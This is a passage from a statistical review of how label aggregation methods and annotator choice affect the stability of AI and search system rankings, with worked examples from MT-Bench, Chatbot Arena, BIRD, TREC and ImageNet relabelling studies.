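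The 28% figure understates the risk for the six real models, which are not evenly spaced. One gap is 11.1 points and the other four are between 0.8 and 2.9. One pair alone has a 38% chance of swapping, and applying Jha's calculation to the real gaps gives an overall probability of about 60%. Jha also obtained 28% by resampling the real data and took the match as support for the calculation. But Jha resampled the items and kept the same annotators, so the result does not measure how the ranking would change with new annotators, and the match is probably a coincidence.

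## Testing what happens when close items are relabelled

Marginal relabelling tests how much a ranking depends on a few close items, whose labels could easily have been different, whereas subsampling tests how much it depends on who did the labelling. An item is close if its aggregated label would change if a single annotator changed their vote or, under Dawid–Skene, if its posterior probability is near the threshold between two labels. The evaluator changes or re-collects the labels of these items and ranks the systems again.

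There are four ways to do this, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Count the close items.
2. Flip or redraw their labels at random many times, and see how often the ranking changes.
3. Find the fewest flips that would reverse two systems.
4. Ask people to label the close items again.

### Counting and redrawing

Only some close items matter for a given pair of systems. In the example with eight answers and five annotators, A leads B by one item. Relabelling any of the three close items (A2, A3 and B3) reduces A's lead, and relabelling two puts B first. If the number of such items had been no larger than A's lead, no relabelling of close items could have put B first, and the evaluator could have stopped testing.

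The most uncertain items may not be the ones an evaluator needs to relabel. Bonagiri and colleagues list the ten most uncertain responses in MT-Bench: five from Claude-v1, four from Alpaca-13B and one from LLaMA-13B. None came from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-turbo, so relabelling those ten would do almost nothing to settle which model ranks first.

The evaluator can redraw a label by picking each possible label with a probability equal to its share of the votes. The three close items above then each have a 40% chance of changing. A stays ahead in 22% of redraws, ties with B in 43% and falls behind in 35%. Redrawing only these items puts A at a disadvantage, because their original labels all favoured A, as the labels of close items often do for a system that leads narrowly. Redrawing all eight labels is fairer, and leaves A ahead in 38% of redraws, level in 37% and behind in 25%.

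If the evaluator redraws all the labels many times and averages the scores, each system's average is its vote share. Drawing from the Dawid–Skene posterior instead gives the posterior expected credit. Either way, the test treats the items as independent, so it cannot replace subsampling whole annotators.

### The fewest flips that reverse two systems

Suppose each system has n items and each item earns a credit of 1 or 0. Let d be the leader's total credit minus the rival's, so their scores differ by d/n.

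When annotators label each system's outputs separately, one flip can at most take a point from the leader or give a point to the rival. After k flips the gap is at least d − k, so reversing the order requires

k > d.

With a shared answer key, one flip can do both at once, as in Dorner and Hardt's gap indicator. The gap after k flips is then at least d − 2k, and reversing the order requires

k > d/2.

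Some flips change the gap by less than the amount used to calculate these limits. If an answer can be partly correct, changing a label from "correct" to "partly correct" moves the gap by only half a point. In a shared answer key with many possible labels, the new label may match neither system's answer, so the leader loses a point but the rival gains nothing.

In Bonagiri and colleagues' MT-Bench scores, the gaps depend on the aggregation method. Each system has 160 responses, so multiplying a difference in scores by 160 gives the gap in points. The figures for posterior expected credit are approximate because the published scores have only three decimals.

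| Neighbouring systems | Majority vote | Hard Dawid–Skene | Posterior expected credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude-v1 | 6 | 6.5 | 9.9 |
| Claude-v1 and Vicuna-13B | 42.5 | 28 | 25 |
| Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B | 52.5 | 53.5 | 53.1 |
| Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B | 10.5 | 27.5 | 25.4 |

Two full-credit changes would reverse the top two systems under majority vote, and four would do so under hard Dawid–Skene. Under posterior expected credit, the credit changes would have to total more than 1.1 points. For example, two responses could each shift by 0.6, or twelve by 0.1.

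Under majority vote, a single vote might even be enough. MT-Bench's annotators chose between two responses, so each of their 3,355 votes became two of the 6,710 labels. If one annotator's choice between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo decided the labels of both responses, reversing it could move the gap by two points.

### How large the changes are likely to be

The stability of the order at the top depends on the gap relative to the typical size of its changes, and the formula Φ(−g/σ) from the previous section converts this ratio into a chance of reversal. Posterior expected credit has the smallest gap in the table, but its credits also tend to change less when votes change, so the table doesn't show that its order is the least stable.

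Suppose relabelling independently affects 30 of the top two systems' 320 responses. It typically changes a credit by 0.5 under the two methods that round and by 0.2 under posterior expected credit.

| | Gap | Typical change in the gap | Chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.5 | 2.7 | 29% |
| Hard Dawid–Skene | 3.5 | 2.7 | 10% |
| Posterior expected credit | 1.1 | 1.1 | 15% |

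Posterior expected credit keeps these two systems in order more reliably than majority vote if its credits vary less than about 75% as much. To do better than hard Dawid–Skene, its credits must vary less than about a third as much. The 30 responses and the sizes of the changes are invented, but an evaluator who has the votes can measure both by redrawing the votes.

The published MT-Bench figures allow a rough estimate of the risk that relabelling would change which system comes first. Suppose that the most probable labels for the top two systems' responses have an average probability of about 0.935, the same as for all responses, and that any doubt is between neighbouring levels, which are half a point apart. Redrawing all 320 labels from the posterior would then typically change the gap between the two systems by at most 2.3 points, and GPT-3.5-turbo would come first in up to 31% of redraws.

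The same reasoning can give a threshold for a whole leaderboard. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, studied BIRD, a benchmark in which AI systems turn questions into queries in the database language SQL. A system scores a point when its query returns the same result as a reference query, so the reference queries are a shared answer key. Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 37% of them are wrong, or 564 out of N = 1,534. Correcting one moves the gap between two systems by at most two items. If e corrections are independent and equally likely to favour either system, the standard deviation of the change in the gap, as a share of N, is at most

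2√e / N,

which is 3.1 percentage points here. A lead would have to exceed 1.645 times that, or 5.09 points, for 95% confidence that it would survive the corrections. The top system did not lead any of the next 20 by that much.

This threshold is probably too high, because it assumes that every correction moves the gap by two items, although many corrections would affect both systems equally. If only a quarter of them changed the gap, by one item each, the threshold would fall to 1.3 points. Another of Zhou and colleagues' results also suggests that the threshold is too high. With as much noise as they assumed, the ranking of 30 systems on these questions should have agreed with the ranking on BIRD's hidden test set at a tau of about 0.41, but the actual tau was 0.664. They suspect that the hidden set contains similar errors, but they also acknowledge that they may have overestimated the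 noise. The threshold could instead be too low, because corrections that mostly favour one system could overturn a lead of more than 5.09 points.

In the worst case for BIRD, each of the 564 corrections would cut the leader's margin by two items, and together they could overturn a lead of 73 points. The figure for random changes is much smaller because they partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of their number instead of in proportion to it.

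Flipping labels at random estimates how often the order would change if labelling mistakes were independent and as common as the evaluator assumes. Counting the fewest flips needed to reverse the order can rule out a reversal if the count is large enough. For example, if a reversal takes 40 flips and at most 20 labels could be wrong, no pattern of mistakes could have reversed the order. A small count shows that a few particular changes would reverse the order, but not that they are likely to happen together.

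### Dropping votes from a leaderboard

When a leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model, every vote affects every score, so counting points no longer gives the fewest changes. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, use an approximation instead:

1. Fit the model to all the votes and rank the systems.
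2. Take two systems with similar scores, and estimate how much the gap between them would change if each vote were missing.
3. Drop the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. Refit the model to the remaining votes and check whether the order has reversed.

The check takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. Any reversal it finds is real, because the last step recalculates the scores exactly. But it can miss a small set of votes that would reverse the ranking, so the numbers it gives are upper limits on the fewest votes needed.

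On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers, dropping two of 57,477 votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect in the Bradley–Terry model, where a vote affects the scores roughly in proportion to how unexpected it was. If a system has a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score about 19 times as much as a win raises it.

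| Source of the results | Votes or games dropped to change first place | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 10,501 |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 |
| MT-Bench | 92 | 3,355 |

The basketball result suggests that this fragility is not limited to human judgements of chatbots. Any ranking with two close competitors at the top can depend on a handful of results. The top two on Chatbot Arena were versions of the same model, so a user would probably have lost little by choosing the wrong one. Dropping two votes at random would almost never matter, because the chance of picking those two votes is about one in 1.7 billion. But in an earlier study that Huang and colleagues describe, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

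Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because it used expert annotators and carefully designed questions. It also had only six systems, and its leader may have been further ahead. Yet when Bonagiri and colleagues apply majority vote to MT-Bench, two full-credit changes reverse the top two. Part of the difference probably comes from the scoring. Under Bradley–Terry, which takes the opponent's strength into account, Claude-v1 replaces GPT-4 after 92 votes are dropped. Bonagiri and colleagues' conversion counts a win over the weakest system as much as a win over the strongest, and it puts GPT-3.5-turbo second. An evaluator should therefore test the scoring method used for the published ranking, since a result for another method may not carry over.

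### Having people judge search results again

Simulating label changes requires assumptions about which labels could change. Collecting new labels provides evidence instead, and researchers who evaluate search systems have done this for decades. They usually relabel every judged document, so their results include the effect of relabelling documents that weren't close.

The best-known study is Voorhees (2000), *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*. Three assessors judged documents for the same 50 search topics, and Voorhees created new label sets by choosing one assessor's judgments for each topic. The assessors often disagreed. Two assessors agreed on less than half of the documents that at least one of them considered relevant. The rankings of the search systems were still similar across these sets, with a mean tau of 0.938.

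Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton had found the same pattern earlier. They suggested that it arises because the systems' scores average over many queries and because assessors disagree mainly about borderline documents. Voorhees's way of mixing assessors also helps to keep the rankings similar. Two label sets use the same assessor for a third of the topics on average, and each set combines judgments from all three assessors, so a strict assessor has less influence than if she had judged every topic.

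A more recent check found less agreement. For a 2022 evaluation of systems that use English queries to search documents in other languages, a second assessor relabelled the documents for 28 combinations of topic and language. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The last column uses nDCG@20, a score that is higher when a system places the most relevant documents near the top of its first 20 results.

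| Language | Topics | Systems' runs | Documents first judged relevant | Of these, relevant to the second assessor | Tau between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 12 | 52 | 637 | 300 (47%) | 0.829 |
| Russian | 8 | 60 | 356 | 193 (54%) | 0.777 |
| Persian | 8 | 60 | 90 | 11 (12%) | 0.650 |

Lawrie and colleagues conclude that the order of the systems may not change much with a different assessor. That seems reasonable for Chinese, but for Persian a tau of 0.65 means that about 310 of the 1,770 pairs of runs changed order (ignoring ties). With so few topics, chance also matters more than it would in the full evaluation. Still, the Persian rankings agreed on more than four-fifths of the pairs even though the assessors agreed on hardly any relevant documents. Large differences between the runs probably explain much of this.

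The Persian labels also show why an evaluator should count only the close items that can affect a score. The assessors used four grades, and 87% of their disagreements were between the lowest two, "not relevant" and "not that valuable". Neither grade earns credit, so relabelling those documents could not have changed the ranking.

New labels can also repeat an old bias if people produce them under the same conditions. Sakai, Tao and Zeng (2022), in *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation*, collected eight labels for each of 32,375 topic-document pairs. For four of the labels, the assessors saw the documents in random order. For the other four, they first saw the documents that many systems had ranked highly, which tended to make them favour those documents. System rankings based on labels from the same order were similar to each other, but those based on labels from different orders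 could differ considerably. An evaluator who relabels close items should therefore use new annotators, hide the earlier votes and the systems' names, and show the items in random order.

### Corrected benchmarks

Researchers who correct a benchmark's labels can compare the rankings before and after. When Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 ImageNet classifiers on the mislabelled images alone, correcting the labels almost reversed the order. NASNet fell from first place to 29th, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The overall ranking did not change because the images with a clear correction made up only 2.9% of the test set.

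Their study also shows how many errors a search for suspicious labels can miss. An algorithm flagged about 11% of ImageNet's images, and crowdworkers checked only those. When experts later looked at a sample of the other images, they found problems with 16% of the labels. That would raise the total share of wrong labels from the 6% the crowdworkers confirmed to about 20%. Annotators can agree on a wrong label, so anyone relabelling close items should also include a random sample of the rest.

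More recent corrections have usually changed scores more than rankings. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compared 103 models on a sample of ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images. Accepting corrected labels alongside the original ones raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. Tau between the original and corrected rankings was 0.90, which means about 260 of the 5,253 pairs of models changed order. In *KnowVis* (2026), people corrected an AI judge's mistakes about five image generators. Tau was 0.80, which for five systems without ties means that two neighbouring systems swapped places.

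The ranking on BIRD, by contrast, changed drastically. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, 2026) checked 100 BIRD questions, corrected 48 and tested 16 systems on both versions. The systems moved by five places on average and by up to nine. CHESS rose from seventh to a tie for first as its accuracy went from 62% to 81%. The Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after the corrections was 0.32. Before the corrections, the ranking on the 100 questions was similar to the ranking on the full set of 1,534, with a correlation of 0.85, so the small sample alone does not explain the change.

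New labels are only part of the explanation, however. Jin and colleagues also rewrote 19 of the questions, revised the background information for 17 and altered some of the data, then reran the systems. CHESS gained 26 questions, 12 of them where only the reference query had changed. SFT CodeS-15B's accuracy fell from 56% to 52%. It had a net gain of three questions where only the reference query had changed, but a net loss of seven where the question or background information had changed too. To isolate the effect of the labels, an evaluator would have to change only the labels and keep the questions and the systems' answers fixed.

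## What tests of aggregation methods have found

Researchers have tested aggregation methods in simulations and on classifier outputs, judgements of search results and chatbot answers. Most tests measured only one or two criteria. Some counted correct labels without ranking systems. Others ranked systems and compared the ranking with a trusted one, but did not drop annotators to see whether the order changed.

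### Label accuracy

In simulations, Dawid–Skene can recover labels more accurately than majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) gave each item three, five or seven votes from simulated annotators, some of them adversarial. Over 60 runs, Dawid–Skene's labels were six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority vote's. The advantage fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points without adversarial annotators, and rose to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. A confusion matrix can represent this difference between error types, which is lost in a single accuracy figure.

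The same study tested a simpler remedy, which gives more weight to annotators who agree with the consensus. With three votes per item, this method was exactly as accurate as majority vote, probably because each annotator supplied a third of the consensus that determined her weight. The consensus was also wrong on a fifth of the items, so even adversarial annotators ended up with nearly the maximum weight.

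These tests measured the accuracy of labels and did not compare rankings. If mistakes were equally common for every system and every label, raising accuracy from 80% to 86.5% would increase the measured gap between two systems from 60% to 73% of the true gap, which should make their order easier to detect. However, the order might not depend any less on which annotators took part, because Dawid–Skene may get its extra accuracy by relying on a few good annotators.

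The advantage is also less dependable on real labels. Li, Ren and Kanoulas (2021), in *CrowdGP*, note that probabilistic models have not consistently beaten majority vote across varied benchmarks. They attribute this to the models' assumption that items are unrelated. Their model uses the similarity between documents to infer their labels, and it recovered labels better than the leading alternatives on two crowdsourced document relevance datasets.

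*On aggregating labels from multiple crowd workers to infer relevance of documents* (Hosseini, Cox and colleagues, 2012) compared majority vote with expectation maximization (EM), which estimated the workers' accuracy and the documents' relevance together. The tests used simulations and crowdworkers' labels from a 2010 book-search evaluation. EM gave more accurate labels and also ranked the search systems more accurately. Its advantage was clearest when each document had few labels and their quality varied.

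### Ten classifiers and seven sets of labels

Jung and Lease looked for the same link across more methods. They built seven sets of labels by merging the outputs of ten document classifiers, then used each set to score and rank those classifiers. Two methods, majority vote and EM, used only the classifiers' outputs. The other five also learned from crowdworkers' labels. Of these five, one adjusted the share of votes a document needed to count as relevant, and four were standard machine-learning methods, including naive Bayes.

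For each of the seven methods, Jung and Lease measured how well the merged labels matched NIST's judgements and how well the resulting ranking matched the one based on those judgements. They then calculated the correlation between the two across the methods. They repeated this for four performance measures, including specificity, the share of irrelevant documents that a classifier correctly rejects.

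| Performance measure | Range of label quality | Correlation with ranking agreement (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.676 to 0.692 | 0.22 |
| Precision | 0.642 to 0.671 | 0.32 |
| Recall | 0.708 to 0.864 | 0.64 |
| Specificity | 0.518 to 0.632 | 0.69 |

Jung and Lease explain the two low correlations by noting that precision and accuracy barely differed between the label sets. They conclude that accurate labels are critical for evaluating classifiers without expert judgements, but seven methods are too few to establish this. With seven data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the four does. Two of the methods also had identical label quality on every measure, which weakens the evidence further.

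Jung and Lease reported both label quality and final ranking agreement for two of the seven methods, EM and naive Bayes. Of the two, the method with better labels did not have better ranking agreement.

| Performance measure | Label quality, EM | Label quality, naive Bayes | Ranking agreement, EM | Ranking agreement, naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.692 | 0.692 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Precision | 0.671 | 0.661 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
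| Recall | 0.752 | 0.790 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Specificity | 0.632 | 0.594 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The two methods produced equally accurate labels, but one was clearly better at ranking the classifiers by accuracy. For each of the other three measures, the method with the better labels ranked the classifiers slightly worse. Only the difference in ranking by accuracy was statistically significant, so the other three differences could be due to chance.

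Jung and Lease also tried a method that produces no merged labels. For each document, it picks one of the ten classifiers at random and treats that classifier's output as the true label. It scores every classifier against the resulting labels, repeats this with new random picks, and averages the scores. For ranking by accuracy, this method's tau was 0.66, significantly better than EM's 0.60. For the other three measures, the two methods' taus were within 0.02 of each other.

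This experiment is a weak guide to human evaluation because the "annotators" were the classifiers under test. Each classifier's outputs helped determine the labels it was scored against, which raises the score of a classifier that shares the others' mistakes and may lower the score of an unusually good one that disagrees with the rest. Human annotators can also favour a system, but their labels are not the outputs being scored.

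### AWARE against majority vote and EM

Ferrante and colleagues compared the 30 versions of AWARE with four alternatives: an unweighted average of the assessors' scores, majority vote, and EM from two starting points. They judged each method by how well it ranked search systems and how closely it estimated their performance. They did not measure label accuracy, because AWARE produces scores rather than labels.

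Ferrante and colleagues treated each of 31 sets of relevance labels as one assessor. Research groups had submitted these sets, all covering the same ten search topics, to a crowdsourcing exercise in 2012. Ferrante and colleagues used the labels and three performance measures to score the results of 129 systems from a 1999 evaluation and 110 systems from a 2004 one. For every panel size from 2 to 30, they drew 1,000 random panels from the 31 assessors, applied each aggregation method and compared its results with those from the exercise's final, adjudicated labels.

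Ferrante and colleagues compared rankings using AP correlation, a variant of Kendall's tau that penalises mistakes near the top more heavily. They compared scores using the root mean square error, divided by the largest value in the data so that they could average over performance measures. The table gives their averages over all panel sizes, measures and systems.

| Method | Ranking agreement (higher is better) | Score error (lower is better) |
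|---|---|---|
| AWARE, version best at ranking | 0.676 | 0.462 |
| AWARE, version best at estimating scores | 0.661 | 0.395 |
| Unweighted average of assessors' scores | 0.664 | 0.453 |
| Majority vote | 0.659 | 0.476 |
| EM, started from majority vote | 0.618 | 0.707 |
| EM, started from 90% accuracy | 0.614 | 0.733 |

Among the 34 methods, the one that ranked the systems best came 23rd for score error, and the one with the lowest score error came 20th for ranking. Choosing a method by score error would therefore have missed the best ranking, but the loss would have been small. With pairs of systems weighted as in AP correlation, the best version of AWARE ordered about 84% of them correctly and majority vote 83%. The choice of performance measure affected ranking agreement more than the aggregation method did.

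AWARE also had the advantage only in small panels. Majority vote caught up with the unweighted average at 13 assessors, overtook it from 17 and matched the best version of AWARE from 25. But the adjudicated labels may have favoured majority vote, because the organisers of the exercise adjudicated only the documents on which the majority vote of all the submissions differed from NIST's judgements. Ferrante and colleagues point out that a majority vote of nearly all the submissions will naturally come close to labels made in this way.

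With up to 16 assessors, majority vote's score error behaved much like AWARE's. Adding assessors beyond 16 made its scores less accurate, even though larger panels improved its ranking.

EM came near the bottom on both criteria, which is hard to reconcile with Hosseini and colleagues' results. They found that EM's advantage over majority vote was greatest with few labels, whereas Ferrante and colleagues found that EM did better with many assessors. EM may have done poorly because some of the 31 sets of labels came from similar methods and so contained the same mistakes, which violates Dawid–Skene's independence assumption. The two tests show that an evaluator can't rely on EM to rank systems better than majority vote.

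Ferrante and colleagues report that the supervised version, s-AWARE, also did well on the criteria it was designed for, outperforming the leading alternatives on several search collections. But supervision requires some trusted labels, so s-AWARE is not directly comparable with methods that use none.

Ferrante and colleagues could also have used the 1,000 random panels to measure how stable each method's ranking was. Instead, they averaged each method's agreement with the trusted ranking across the panels. A method whose ranking was mediocre with every panel could therefore have the same average as one whose ranking was excellent with some panels and poor with others.

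### STABLEVAL in simulations

Bonagiri and colleagues measured ranking stability directly. They simulated six systems of known quality and compared majority vote, hard Dawid–Skene and posterior expected credit. They varied one feature of a base setting at a time, which produced 24 rows of results. The features were the number of labels per item, the gaps between the systems, and the proportions of hard items and of adversarial, strict and lenient annotators.

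Hard Dawid–Skene had the lowest mean squared error in every row. The paper is inconsistent about what this error measures. Its summary of the findings calls it "latent-label" error, but its diagram of the experiment lists it as error in the systems' scores.

The reported figures must be errors in the systems' scores, not errors per item. With 40% adversarial annotators, majority vote had an error of 0.00842. On a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, every wrong hard label has a squared error of at least 0.25, so if 0.00842 were an error per item, at most 3.4% of the labels could be wrong. But if honest annotators were always right and adversarial ones always wrong, five annotators drawn at random would include an adversarial majority for about 32% of the items, and majority vote would label those items wrongly.

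Bonagiri and colleagues present their simulations as evidence that recovering labels is a different goal from stable evaluation, but they did not publish label accuracy for any setting. Their results compare score error, ranking accuracy and stability.

Posterior expected credit had a lower error than majority vote in 17 of the 24 rows, a higher error in six and an equal error in one, although the paper describes its error as consistently lower. The largest difference was with three labels per item, where its error was 0.00571 and majority vote's was 0.00478. This is not surprising, because posterior expected credit pulls scores towards the overall average most strongly when items have few labels.

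Bonagiri and colleagues report stability only for three, five, seven and nine labels per item. The table shows the settings with three and nine. The agreement column compares each method's ranking with the true ranking.

| Labels per item | Method | Score error (× 1,000) | Agreement with the true ranking (Kendall's tau) | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Majority vote | 4.78 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
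| 3 | Hard Dawid–Skene | 3.59 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| 3 | Posterior expected credit | 5.71 | 0.992 | 0.989 |
| 9 | Majority vote | 1.09 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| 9 | Hard Dawid–Skene | 0.70 | 0.997 | 0.992 |
| 9 | Posterior expected credit | 0.96 | 0.997 | 0.992 |

Hard Dawid–Skene and posterior expected credit were equally stable to three decimal places in all four settings, at 0.989 to 0.992, so skipping the final rounding did not measurably improve stability. Majority vote was slightly less stable, at 0.985 to 0.988. With six systems, swapping two neighbours lowers tau by 0.133, so majority vote produced roughly one extra swap in every 27 to 44 subsets.

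With nine labels, the best method depended on which of the three criteria was used. Majority vote had the highest score error and the least stable ranking, but it was the only method whose full-panel ranking was always correct. The differences were tiny. A tau of 0.997 corresponds to two neighbouring systems being swapped in about one ranking out of 44.

Score error predicted ranking accuracy poorly throughout the simulations. Posterior expected credit had a higher score error than hard Dawid–Skene in all 24 rows, but its ranking was closer to the truth in 11 rows, equally close in 12 and further away in one.

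When the systems were further apart in quality, majority vote estimated their scores less accurately but ranked them more accurately. With systems close in quality, its score error was 0.00059 and it put 96.9% of pairs in the right order. With systems far apart, its error was 0.00262 and it ordered 99.8% of pairs correctly. Larger gaps make systems easier to rank, but a method that pulls scores towards the average moves the scores more when they are far apart.

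A figure caption in the paper appears to swap the values for these two settings. It lists the "tight" qualities as 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.20, and the "wide" ones as 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, although the second list spans a narrower range. The results fit the settings' names but not the listed values, so the mistake is probably in the caption.

Adversarial annotators affected the scores far more than the rankings. As their share rose from zero to 40%, majority vote's score error quadrupled, from 0.00202 to 0.00842, but the share of pairs it ordered correctly fell only from 99.8% to 98.8%. With 40% adversarial annotators, hard Dawid–Skene still ordered 99.7% of pairs correctly, and posterior expected credit ordered 99.8% correctly.

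Modelling annotators helped less when some items were hard. Hard Dawid–Skene's score error was a third of majority vote's when no items were hard, but 60% of majority vote's when 20% of items were. This is plausible because Dawid–Skene doesn't account for an item's difficulty.

### STABLEVAL on human labels

Bonagiri and colleagues could measure stability but not accuracy on real judgements, because the systems' true scores were unknown. The table shows the average standard deviation of a system's rank across subsets of annotators (lower is more stable).

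| Dataset | Systems | Annotators | Majority vote | Hard Dawid–Skene | Posterior expected credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 6 | 65 | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 6 | 2 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| ConvAbuse | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS | 2 | 169 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The main evidence for posterior expected credit comes from MT-Bench. Ranks under this method varied 24% less than under majority vote and 12% less than under hard Dawid–Skene, even though it produced the smallest gap between the top two systems. The average difference between a system's best and worst rank was 0.667 for both posterior expected credit and hard Dawid–Skene, and 1.000 for majority vote.

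It is hard to judge how much these differences matter because Bonagiri and colleagues publish no standard errors for them. If there were ten subsets, a single swap between two systems whose ranks otherwise never changed would raise the average deviation by 0.1, more than the difference between majority vote and posterior expected credit.

The average deviation of ranks can order the methods differently from tau-b, which the paper uses to define stability. Suppose that three separate pairs of neighbours each swap in 7.2% of the subsets under majority vote, and two pairs each swap in 12.8% under hard Dawid–Skene. Both patterns match the published deviations and ranges, but the mean tau would be 0.971 for majority vote and 0.966 for hard Dawid–Skene, making majority vote more stable. Posterior expected credit would still come first, at 0.974, if two pairs each swapped in 9.7% of subsets. The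 real pattern of swaps may be different, but the published figures don't determine whether majority vote or hard Dawid–Skene is more stable by tau-b.

In their six conversions of MT-Bench's pairwise votes into labels, Bonagiri and colleagues varied the credit for a tie and, in one version, dropped ties altogether. Under posterior expected credit, the top two systems scored as follows:

| Treatment of ties | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4's lead |
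|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a loss | 0.754 | 0.724 | 0.030 |
| Credit of 0.25 | 0.806 | 0.792 | 0.014 |
| Credit of 0.5 (main analysis) | 0.847 | 0.840 | 0.007 |
| Credit of 0.75 | 0.888 | 0.887 | 0.001 |
| Same as a win | 0.930 | 0.939 | −0.009 |
| Dropped | 0.873 | 0.870 | 0.003 |

GPT-4's lead shrinks steadily as ties earn more credit, probably because GPT-3.5-turbo tied more often. The ranking therefore depends partly on how much credit a tie should earn, which adding annotators could not settle.

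Bonagiri and colleagues take the otherwise unchanged ranking as evidence that their gains come from modelling disagreement rather than from the conversion. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because all six versions used posterior expected credit with the full panel. To test it, they would have had to repeat the subsampling under each conversion and compare the three methods each time.

On the medical summaries, posterior expected credit was the least stable method, but the evidence is even weaker. The data consist of 78 labels on 39 summaries, with four to eight summaries per system. There were only two annotators, so each subset was a single person and there were two rankings to compare.

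In the published ranges, a system's rank differed between the two annotators by an average of 1.000 places under majority vote and hard Dawid–Skene, and by 1.167 under posterior expected credit. The deviations of 0.503 and 0.587 are in the same proportion. Across all six systems, the ranks moved by a total of six places under the first two methods and seven under posterior expected credit, so the whole difference in stability is one place.

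The choice of aggregation method changed the full-panel ranking of the medical summaries. Majority vote ranked the system coded SPNXTA first, with a score of 0.750, while both model-based methods ranked VNCH8M first. Five of the six systems changed rank between majority vote and posterior expected credit. There is no trusted ranking to show which method was right.

ConvAbuse and QAGS have only two systems each, so they cannot distinguish between the methods. QAGS is also an odd test of ranking because one of its systems summarised articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, while the other summarised articles from the XSUM collection. The gap between their scores therefore reflects the articles as well as the systems. It was 0.26 under majority vote and 0.19 under the other two methods, large enough that the systems kept the same order in every subset.

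### How often the goals conflicted

These tests report the following criteria:

| Test | Criteria |
|---|---|
| *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* | Label accuracy |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Label accuracy, ranking accuracy |
| Jung and Lease | Label quality, score correlation, ranking accuracy |
| Ferrante and colleagues (AWARE) | Score error, ranking accuracy |
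| Bonagiri and colleagues, simulations | Score error, ranking accuracy, stability in four settings |
| Bonagiri and colleagues, human labels | Stability |

None of these tests of aggregation methods reports both label accuracy and ranking stability for the same data, so they neither show a conflict between the two goals nor directly test for one.

The nearest substitute is to compare score error with ranking stability in STABLEVAL's simulations. Comparing three methods in pairs across four settings gives 12 comparisons. In seven, the method with the lower score error also had the more stable ranking. In four, all between hard Dawid–Skene and posterior expected credit, the rankings were equally stable. In the remaining comparison, with three labels per item, majority vote had a lower score error than posterior expected credit but a less stable ranking.

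Conflicts with ranking accuracy were more common. The AWARE version with the best scores did not give the best ranking, and posterior expected credit often ranked the simulated systems more accurately than hard Dawid–Skene, even though posterior expected credit had larger score errors. Of these cases, only Jung and Lease's comparison of EM and naive Bayes involved label quality, and most of the differences it found were too small to be significant.

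Bonagiri and colleagues distinguish label recovery from stability, citing hard Dawid–Skene, which had the lowest error in the simulations but was less stable than posterior expected credit on MT-Bench. These two results come from different data. When the researchers measured both criteria on the same simulated data, no method was more stable than hard Dawid–Skene.

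## Spending a label budget: more items, more labels per item or more annotators

When a ranking proves unstable, the usual remedy is to collect more labels. An evaluator can label new items, add labels to existing items, or bring in new annotators. Adding labels to existing items improves label accuracy the most. If every annotator is right 75% of the time and they make mistakes independently, the majority of three is right 84.4% of the time and the majority of five 89.6%. For comparing systems, however, the same money is usually better spent on new items with one label each, with the work spread over more annotators.

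### One label per item

Dorner and Hardt proved part of this for two classifiers scored against a shared answer key. In their model, the worse classifier is right with probability p and the better one with probability p + ε. An evaluator draws n items at random and collects an odd number k of labels for each. Each label is right with probability q, above one half, and the majority label goes into the answer key. With the budget of nk labels fixed, they ask which k gives the better classifier the best chance of scoring higher.

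The answer depends on the mean of the gap indicator, which is the measured difference in accuracy between the classifiers. With perfect labels it would be ε. A wrong label reverses the indicator's sign, so the mean is

qε − (1 − q)ε = (2q − 1)ε.

For q = 0.75, the expected gap is half the true gap. Three votes per item raise label accuracy to 84.4% and the expected gap to 0.6875ε, which is 1.375 times as large, but they require three times as many labels. Using those labels on three times as many items would leave the expected gap unchanged and divide its random error by √3, or 1.73. The extra items help more because three votes hardly reduce the random error per item, since the indicator is still +1 or −1 whenever the classifiers disagree. In general, three votes multiply the expected gap by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which never exceeds 1.5.

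Suppose the classifiers are right 82% and 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, and the evaluator can collect 3,000 labels. The last column is approximate and counts a tie as half.

| Labels per item | Items | Label accuracy | Chance that the better classifier scores higher |
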